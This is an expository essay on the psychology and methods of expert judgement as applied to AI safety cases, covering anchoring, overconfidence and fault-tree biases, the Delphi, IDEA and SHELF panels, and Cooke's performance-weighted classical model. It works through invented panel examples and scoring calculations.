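Anchoring means being pulled towards a number seen or thought of first. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

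Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, later pooled 2,601 measurements of anchoring. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's conventions, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it varied enormously between experiments. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, as on the wheel, and when people had an incentive to be accurate. An earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also lists knowledge of the subject as a factor that reduces the effect.

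Anchoring also affects professionals. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased* summarises a meta-analysis of experiments on judges and juries, which concluded that anchoring occurs in legal decisions and that its strength depends on the situation.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments compared two ways of eliciting probabilities. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group gave a value that they thought had a 10% chance of being too low or a 10% chance of being too high. A second group saw the median answers and gave the odds that the truth lay on the side the first group thought likely. Without bias in either group, the odds would have been nine to one, but the median was three to one. The first group was overconfident, since events to which it gave a 10% chance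 happened 24% of the time. The second was underconfident, since events to which it gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the first group started from their best guesses and the second from even odds, and that neither moved far enough.

The numbers that an assessor of a safety claim sees, such as the developer's target of 95% or colleagues' figure for the previous model, are likely to be more relevant than a number from a wheel of fortune. Some movement towards a relevant number is reasonable because the number carries information, but the wheel experiment cannot show how much movement would be too much.

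### Long chains and very small probabilities

Anchoring may also distort an overall judgement of an argument with many parts. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had only a 48% chance of winning, the same figure as in the seven-part argument. The usual explanation is that people start from the 90% and do not reduce it enough. Someone who reads a long safety case and gives one figure for the whole may make the same mistake. This is a reason to calculate the figure from the parts, provided the figures for the parts are sound.

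Experiments give little evidence that people can distinguish between very small doubts. Some of Alpert and Raiffa's students gave 99.8% ranges instead of 98% ranges, so their misses should have been ten times rarer. They missed 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the 98% ranges. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) discusses people's estimates of how often 41 causes of death occur. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower span than the true frequencies. If assessors of safety claims do the same, the difference between 99% and 99.9% in their answers may mean very little, even though the doubt is ten times smaller at 99.9%.

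### How the possibilities are divided

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), used a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition system, the fuel system and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches.

Other participants saw a tree with three branches removed. They should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved only some. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, raising that category by only about half as much as they should have. Splitting one branch into two also made people think its problems were more common.

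*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors on fault trees with missing causes, though they still did not fully allow for what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main problem was availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes that are not on the page come to mind less easily.

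Similarly, an assessor of a safety case who sees four written defeaters for the claim that an evaluation is representative will probably give too little weight to the ones nobody has written down. Graydon and Holloway showed that some formulas give different totals when an analyst regroups the hazards. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the experts' own figures would change too, so a formula unaffected by regrouping solves only part of the problem. Giving too little weight to unlisted failure modes would make people too confident about a new AI hazard, where the list is least complete.

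### People with a stake in the answer

The errors described so far occur even when nobody wants a particular answer, and several persisted when experimenters paid for accuracy. Developers who must defend their own system have an additional reason to err. Strigini connects this with the "illusion of control", the tendency of most people to rate their own risk of accidents as below average. He notes that programmers who have just fixed a bug are often wrongly convinced that the program is now correct. He also cites an experiment in which software engineers consistently believed they found more bugs by testing than by inspecting the code, when the records showed the opposite.

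None of this evidence separates motive from ordinary error, which requires assigning the stake at random. In the 1990s, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be plaintiffs or defendants in a mock lawsuit. Both sides read the same case file and were offered a bonus for accurately predicting the judge's award. Plaintiffs still predicted higher awards than defendants did. The bias could be stronger in developers, who may have spent years on a system, while the participants had been given their side only minutes before. It could also be weaker, because developers know far more about what they are judging. The experiment supports asking people without a stake, but gives no basis for subtracting a fixed amount from a developer's figure.

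### What reduced the errors

Training with feedback has the most evidence behind it. Alpert and Raiffa gave students a detailed report on their first ten answers and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" In later experiments, Schaefer and Borcherding gave feedback over four sessions, and Pickhardt and Wallace over five or six. Lichtenstein and colleagues report these miss rates for 98% ranges, which should be 2%:

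| Experiment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two business school groups | 39% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, mixed group | 21% | 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 39% | 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five rounds | 32% | 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six rounds | 46% | 24% |

Training typically removed about half of the misses but left people far from calibrated. Pickhardt and Wallace found that offering course credit made no difference. In another experiment, instructions to check that the 50% range held half the probability worsened calibration, because most people narrowed the range.

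Evidence is mixed on the common advice to ask for the extremes before the best guess, so that the best guess cannot act as an anchor. In an experiment by Selvidge, students' 98% ranges missed the truth 16% of the time when they gave the extremes first, but only 8% when they gave the middle values first. Some support for the advice comes from the IDEA procedure's four-step question, which asks for both limits, then a best guess, and then confidence in the range. *How To Survey Confidence* reports that experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time with this question, much better than in previous studies. However, the improvement may have come from letting people choose their own confidence level, which the question also does.

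Haran asked participants to divide 100% probability among intervals that covered every possible value, rather than to state limits. The ranges calculated from their answers contained the truth more often than ranges they stated directly.

Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's answer might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that writing down such reasons made people's confidence somewhat more realistic, while writing down supporting reasons did not. Schley and Weingarten also found weaker anchoring where experimenters had used a debiasing technique. Searching for defeaters is a form of this exercise, but the fault-tree results suggest that assessors will still neglect whatever the search misses.

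### From general knowledge to a safety claim

Most of the experiments asked students questions with definite answers. When an assessor is "99% confident that this evaluation is representative", nobody can look up the answer, and assessors may not even agree on what would count as representative. Strigini argues that the laboratory results are still useful as counterexamples, because they refute the assumption that intuitive judgement of evidence can generally be trusted. However, they cannot show how far wrong a particular engineer is.

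The effects of wording and of incomplete lists probably carry over to safety claims, since they appeared among people working in their own field. The size of the errors does not carry over, and for a single figure even the direction is uncertain, because different questions about the same quantities produced both overconfidence and underconfidence. Correcting every 99% to some lower number would therefore be guesswork. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that such a correction is valid only if the real questions are as hard as the ones used to measure the error. The corrected numbers may also break the rules of probability that propagation depends on, for instance by no longer adding up to one.

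Experts might be better than students at judging evaluations, for reasons the experiments could not detect. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, think it plausible that expert judgement deserves extra weight where the expert understands the local causes well, as a civil engineer understands why a beam fails. They expect the advantage to be smallest where there is little history and the causes are poorly understood. They also note that experiments almost always use questions with known answers, which favours experts, whereas real judgements about major accidents go beyond the available data.

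According to Strigini, experts can acquire this kind of expertise only if they have seen many similar cases, learned how they turned out, and had evidence that was relevant to the outcome. An assessor of AI evaluations may have seen many that turned out to be unrepresentative, but can hardly have seen the hundreds of confirmed successes needed to learn when 99% confidence is justified. For the same reason, Strigini considers it more reasonable to trust an experienced engineer who says a system will miss a very high target than one who says it will meet it.

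## Delphi and other guided panels: the procedures and the trials of them

When several experts answer the same question, their individual errors may cancel out. The errors will not cancel if everyone has read the same misleading test report, and a meeting can increase the error if the most senior person speaks first. Guided panels are meant to let experts share what they know without letting the most senior or persistent people decide the answer. They also need a rule for aggregation, or combining several experts' judgements of one question into a single judgement.

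### Delphi

The Delphi method came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described its purpose in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. A decade earlier, they had asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-size atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The exercise showed only that a panel's answers could converge, because nobody could check either range.

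A typical Delphi study now has five steps:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and, working alone, writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary without names. It usually gives the median, the range covering the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments for higher and lower values.
3. Each expert reads the summary and either revises the estimate or keeps it.
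4. The facilitator repeats the summary and revision until the answers stop changing much, or for a number of rounds fixed in advance.
5. The facilitator combines the final answers with a formula, usually giving every expert equal weight.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains the purpose of each feature. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Feedback through a facilitator removes discussion that serves participants' own interests rather than the problem. Combining the final answers with a formula eases the pressure to conform, because nobody has to agree.

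Delphi still puts some pressure on experts to conform. In the version that *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes, the facilitator invites experts whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. Experts near the median don't have to defend their answers, so moving towards it is easier than defending an outlying answer.

Delphi is also slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, which tests language models as panellists, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months.

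### IDEA and SHELF

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts first research a question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them by email, online or in person. A facilitator asks the experts with the highest and lowest answers to explain their reasoning. Each expert then gives another private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the risk of AI-enabled cyber attacks.

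To estimate a quantity, experts answer the four-step question by giving a lower limit, an upper limit, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, rescaled every range to 80%. Suppose an expert thinks a company would need between 10 and 50 hours to withdraw an AI system, with a best guess of 20, and is 60% sure of the range. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives a range of 6.7 to 60 hours. This adjustment is rough, and experts can correct it in the second round if it misrepresents their judgement.

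IDEA drops the fourth question when experts are estimating the probability of an event, and asks only for a lowest, highest and best estimate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, acknowledge that the limits have no clear meaning when the event can happen only once. If an expert puts the chance that a company will comply between 60% and 90%, no outcome could show that range to be wrong. The researchers ask for limits mainly because this makes people think harder about the best estimate.

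The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, has experts agree on a joint judgement instead of averaging their individual ones. Experts first write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then shows these judgements to the group and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can accept that answer without giving up their own opinions, since the observer would take some account of everyone's arguments.

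| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts cannot see | Who gave which answer, and often who is on the panel | Who gave which estimate, though people may reveal this in discussion | Others' first judgements, until everyone has written one |
| What they can discuss | Only what the facilitator passes on in writing | Evidence, reasoning and the meaning of the question | Everything, usually in one room |
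| Who combines the judgements | The facilitator, with a formula | The analyst, with a formula | The experts, by agreement |

An outsider can repeat the calculation that combines the experts' estimates in Delphi or IDEA. Hanea and colleagues object that when a group reaches consensus by talking, nobody can trace how much each expert's opinion counted. The imaginary observer in SHELF gives the discussion a clearer goal, but a persuasive speaker can still influence what the group thinks the observer would believe.

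### One claim, five experts, two rounds

In an invented example, five experts assess the claim that a developer will withdraw its AI system within a day. One of them, Expert E, once saw a company pass every drill and then argue for a week before withdrawing a profitable product. In the summary, the facilitator reports a median of 80%, with the middle half of the answers between 70% and 90%, and reduces E's story to "one expert doubts management's willingness".

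| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 90% |
| Expert B | 90% | 90% |
| Expert C | 80% | 80% |
| Expert D | 70% | 80% |
| Expert E | 20% | 60% |
| Mean | 71% | 80% |
| Median | 80% | 80% |
| Average of log-odds | 77% | 82% |

The last row uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. At 80% the odds are 4, and at 20% they are 1/4. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so equal and opposite opinions cancel out when averaged. The logarithms of the five first-round odds average 1.20, which converts back to a probability of 77%.

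Between the rounds, the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 75 percentage points to 30. If a real emergency comes and the company refuses to act, the revisions will have worsened the Brier score of the mean from 0.50 to 0.64, because the panel moved away from the one person with relevant experience. If the company complies, the same revisions improve the score from 0.08 to 0.04. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show whether the panel's forecast became more accurate.

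Averaging helps even without a second round, because the mean's Brier score can never be worse than the average of the individual scores. In the first round, that average is 0.58 if the company refuses. A panel procedure therefore has to beat a simple average of private answers, not just the typical expert.

The choice of formula matters most at the high confidence levels that safety arguments need. If four experts say 99.9% and the fifth says 90%, the median is 99.9%, the average of log-odds gives 99.7%, and the mean is 97.9%. Each part of the seven-part argument needed about 99.3%, so the claim passes with the median or the log-odds average but fails with the mean, which preserves a lone expert's doubt better. The log-odds average is very sensitive to extreme answers. In the first round of the example, changing expert A's 95% to 99.9% would raise the log-odds average from 77% to 88%, but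 the mean by only one point. If any expert says 100%, the log-odds average is useless, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

None of the three formulas accounts for how much evidence the experts share. Suppose two assessors start at 50%, and each moves to 80% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone with both pieces should be at 94%, but every averaging rule gives 80%. If both assessors had read the same report, 80% would be right. Discussion can reveal whether the experts are relying on the same evidence, but Delphi's short summaries may not.

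### What the trials found

RAND tested Delphi in 1968 on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In each new round they saw the median of the previous answers and the range that contained the middle half of them. Dalkey reports that between the first and second rounds the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The gain in accuracy was small compared with how far the answers converged.

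The comparison with ordinary discussion was less decisive. Two groups of five answered half the questions by anonymous questionnaire and half in a structured meeting. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and the meeting on 7, a split that chance could easily produce. In another experiment, 23 students revised their answers after anonymous feedback, which improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then talked in small groups and answered privately again, and nine medians improved while eight got worse.

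A study by Campbell, which Dalkey summarises, gave a clearer result. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Those using Delphi were more accurate on 13, and those free to use any method were more accurate on two. When the teams later met to agree on answers, the Delphi teams made seven out of nine answers worse, while the other teams improved six out of nine.

Sackman (1974), of RAND, was not persuaded by these results. In *Delphi Assessment*, he judged Delphi by the standards of social experiments and concluded that it was unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated". He wanted more rigorous questionnaire methods to replace it.

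Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of Delphi trials in their review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright caution that laboratory versions differ from Delphi as its inventors conceived it, for example in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get.

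#### Tests of IDEA

Most of the evidence on IDEA comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. About 150 people, in groups of roughly ten, used IDEA on 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish leader by a given date. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants' Brier scores improved after discussion. An earlier analysis, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016), reported that the method did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes.

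Every group in the tournament that gave two estimates held a discussion in between, so the gain might have come just from considering the question a second time. Participants who posted more comments and links had better scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion helps, but it could also mean that diligent people both post more and forecast better.

Hemming and colleagues tried IDEA on a scientific subject. They recruited 76 people and randomly divided them into eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. Fifty-eight stayed for the second round. The average of a group's answers almost always beat the answers of its individual members, and the results improved further after discussion. But all eight groups had the discussion, so this trial can't separate its effect from that of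 simple reconsideration either.

The participants' comments suggest how discussion could help. On a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef, one person answered 60, realised the mistake after seeing the group's feedback, and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Another participant had misjudged where the reef was. Two other questions were ambiguous enough to need clarification between rounds, even though the agencies that collected the data had reviewed the questions before the study.

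Experts could easily misread the offline-within-a-day claim too. The day starts when the top-level safety claim becomes false, but an expert might assume it starts when the developer notices. Two experts could then give very different probabilities even if they agreed about how the company would behave. They could resolve the misunderstanding by discussing it, but averaging their numbers would hide it.

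This may be why IDEA's users report more benefit from discussion than Dalkey found. RAND's students couldn't look anything up, and their questions were hard to misunderstand, so they had little to tell one another. The same difference might explain why adding written reasons to the feedback produced no improvement in a small experiment at RAND, even though Hanea and colleagues cite later research suggesting that panels need them to improve.

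### Learning or conforming

The main objection to guided panels is that experts may converge because of social pressure or because they anchor on the first summary. Anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a superior, but experts can still see when they are in a minority. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue from research in social psychology that pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi. They add that a panellist's confidence may reflect status more than expertise, so sharing it could mislead the others.

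Dalkey's data support part of this. Students whose answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and changed them by more. Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. In the first round, questions with more disagreement had larger errors on average, so the spread of answers was a rough guide to their reliability. After feedback, errors were larger for a given spread than in the first round, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

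Participants in the IDEA tournament gave narrower ranges after the discussion phase, but how active they were in the discussion had no significant relation to how wide their ranges were. Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became surer from seeing others' ranges, not from the discussion itself. They also found no reliable relation between how narrow people's ranges were and how accurate they were.

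However, anchoring on the median can't explain all of Dalkey's results. If every student had moved towards the median without crossing it, the median would have stayed where it was. But it moved on 140 questions, usually in the right direction, so some students must have crossed it. Students who kept their first answers also tended to be more accurate than those who changed, so convergence pulled the group's average towards the better-informed people. In the invented panel the opposite happened, because the best-informed person moved towards the others.

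*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* analysed geopolitical forecasts and found that communication between experts made their answers only modestly less independent, and that gains in accuracy made up for the loss.

Whether a panel improves thus depends on who changes their mind. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* with 252 people recruited online. Each answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions and then saw between 6 and 18 answers from earlier participants, with reasons. For every question, two-thirds of those answers contradicted the participant's own, whether or not the participant was right. People's confidence in their first answer made no detectable difference to their willingness to change it. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often. The number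 of answers participants saw affected how often they changed their minds, but not how much their accuracy improved.

Bolger and colleagues used recorded answers because testing real panels takes many participants. Each panel yields only one group result, however many people are on it. They calculate that comparing five-person panels with nine-person panels would take 60 of each, or 840 people in total, to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. An earlier experiment on panel size had at most seven observations per condition.

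Agreement after feedback is weak evidence of accuracy, so a safety case that uses a panel should report the first-round answers as well as the final ones. For the invented panel, reporting only "80%, with answers from 60% to 90%" would leave out that one expert began at 20%, and why. That expert's reason is worth following up even if the average hardly moves, because it is a defeater that the developer could investigate.

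## Cooke's classical model and the record of its use

Delphi and IDEA usually count every panellist equally, because the facilitator doesn't know who deserves more weight. In the invented panel on the offline-within-a-day claim, the expert who had watched a company stall for a week had the same weight as each of the other four. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests the experts before weighting them.

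Experts answer the target questions that the decision depends on. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Their scores on the calibration questions determine how much weight their target answers get. Cooke called this the classical model because the scoring resembles classical hypothesis testing.

### Scoring an expert

For every question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The 5th percentile, for example, is a value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has in effect given the probabilities

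p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

When the true answers are known, the analyst works out what proportion of them fell into each bin. These proportions are s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and the gap between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The gap, I(s, p), is zero if the proportions match exactly and grows as they diverge. If there are N questions and each true answer falls independently into a bin with the probabilities in p, then 2N·I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

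Two invented experts, X and Y, answer 20 calibration questions. For X, the calculation is

2N·I = 40 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) ≈ 1.78.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert X | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| Expert Y | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |

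X's 90% ranges missed the true value four times. Two misses would have been ideal, but chance could easily explain the difference. Y's ranges missed eight times, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about six times in 1,000.

The score depends on the number of questions as well as on the expert. With the same proportions on ten questions, X would score 0.83 and Y 0.10. Scores can also differ by accident. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions but different medians for four of them. One expert's medians were exactly right on those four, but the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so the more accurate expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores when both are above about 0.05.

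An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that anyone gave, including the true answer if known, and usually adds 10% at each end. If bin i covers a share rᵢ of that span, the expert's information score for the question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who gives percentile values of 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the calibration questions. The true answers have almost no effect on the information score, so an expert can raise it just by giving narrower ranges.

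### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If experts X and Y have information scores of 0.55 and 1.15, the products are 0.34 and 0.007. X then gets 98% of the weight, or all of it if the cut-off is 0.05.

Y's narrower ranges made little difference, by design. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, whereas calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*), so calibration dominates the product of the two.

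The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that it leaves experts only one way to maximise their expected weight in the long run, which is to state what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not fix its level. Analysts can use a conventional level such as 0.05, or set it low enough to include every expert. They can also try every possible level and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the calibration questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

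Cooke maintains that giving some experts no weight does not mean rejecting them, because a smaller group has already captured what they know. Their answers still help set the range for each question, and their reasons stay on record. A safety case would need those reasons, since an expert with no weight may be the only one who noticed a defeater.

The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged distribution keeps both ranges as possibilities. Averaging the experts' percentiles would be simpler, but it can give a range that both experts consider very unlikely, such as 5 to 6 in this example.

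### What the professional studies found

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, collected the results of 45 panels, with 521 experts in total, on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes, space debris and banking. All the panels were paid work for organisations that needed the answers, so they are better evidence about working experts than experiments on students are. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted forecast had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than both the equally weighted forecast and the best single expert. In 15 panels, the method gave one expert all the weight.

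Most experts were poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the later record to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts (26%) passed at the 5% level. Professionals answering questions in their own field therefore show the same overconfidence seen in laboratories.

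Combining the experts helped a great deal, even without weights. The equally weighted forecast scored above 0.05 in 38 of the 45 Delft panels.

Neither kind of weighting can correct for a panel in which everyone is wrong. Four experts on a panel about how radioactive material moves through soil answered 31 calibration questions, and the best expert and both combined forecasts each scored 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens found no explanation beyond the small number of experts and bad luck. In a similar case on Cooke's 2022 list, both combined forecasts from a panel of five on antibiotic resistance in Spain scored below 0.0001.

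#### Testing the weights on fresh questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) is the main comparison of performance weights with equal weights. It covers the 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, with 320 experts. Performance weights had a higher combined score in all but one study, typically by a factor of 3.4. The exception was a four-person panel on child health insurance in Nebraska, where performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert with a calibration score of 0.03, although equal weights scored 0.37.

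These results are in-sample. The same questions set the weights and tested them, which favours performance weighting. The fairest test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known in time. Colson and Cooke instead used cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of a panel's calibration questions, tested the forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A panel with ten questions has 45 such splits, each holding back two questions.

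Performance weights still had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. In the update to 49 studies, performance weights scored higher in 42.

The out-of-sample advantage of performance weights came entirely from their narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. In the 49 studies, the average calibration scores were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. That difference is small and hard to measure with two or three held-back questions. But even though performance weights have the better combined score, someone worried mainly about overconfidence in a safety argument might reasonably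 prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

Performance weights also seem to improve best guesses, even though the method does not score experts on them. Colson and Cooke cite a cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reused the same expert answers many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

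### The ice-sheet panel

Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues used the method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (2019). As with many AI hazards, people must make decisions that depend on the future of the ice sheets long before anyone can check the forecasts. Twenty experts answered 16 calibration questions and the target questions about melting ice.

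Cooke's 2022 list gives the scores on the calibration questions:

| | Calibration | Information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Performance weights | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Performance weighting made the forecast narrower and better calibrated, but this was measured on the same questions that had set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi then checked how stable the weights were by recalculating them for each of the 560 ways to hold back three of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had no weight in some divisions and all of it in others.

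Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method of weighting but not any particular set of weights. A decision-maker, however, receives a forecast based on one set. If a slightly different choice of calibration questions could have given most of the weight to a different expert, the decision-maker should also see the forecasts those other choices would have produced.

### The dispute over unequal weights

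Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights would work on questions that had not been used to set them. In 2008, he took 14 of the Delft studies, removed one calibration question at a time, and predicted its answer using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, a result chance could easily explain. Lin and Cheng later ran similar tests and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40.

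Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The forecast for heads rises to

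0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

so the removed tail gets a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Each removal therefore shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the removed toss. Over ten tosses, this lowers the probability given to the actual results by a factor of about 90.

The bias is real, but it also shows how strongly one question can affect the weights. In a nuclear study with 23 calibration questions, one expert had 77% of the weight. Removing one question could change that share to anything from 41% to 100%.

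Small question sets also make it hard to tell good experts from bad ones. Cooke calculated how a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, would score. On ten questions, this expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. On five questions, the chance of outscoring the colleague is 24%. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences, but argues that experts on a panel usually differ that much. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

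Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised the more basic objection that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful.

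Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later tested whether experts' scores differ only by luck. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the experts, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill, and repeated this 1,000 times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

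They also estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about 22% of panels, but this figure is an average p-value, not a share of panels. P-values average 0.5 when luck is the only cause, so an average of 0.22 is compatible with luck being the only cause in up to about 43% of panels. Consistent differences between experts seem common, but an analyst cannot assume that a given panel has them.

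An experiment could still add something, because cross-validation tests the weights only on more calibration questions. A better test would use target questions whose answers arrive later. In one Delft panel that came close to this, five staff of a property investment firm answered calibration questions about published office rents and target questions about rents in the firm's own buildings, which the analysts checked a year later. Over all 31 quantities, performance weights had a calibration score of 0.82 and equal weights 0.005. However, the database treats all 31 as calibration questions, so the performance weights were calculated partly from the later answers.

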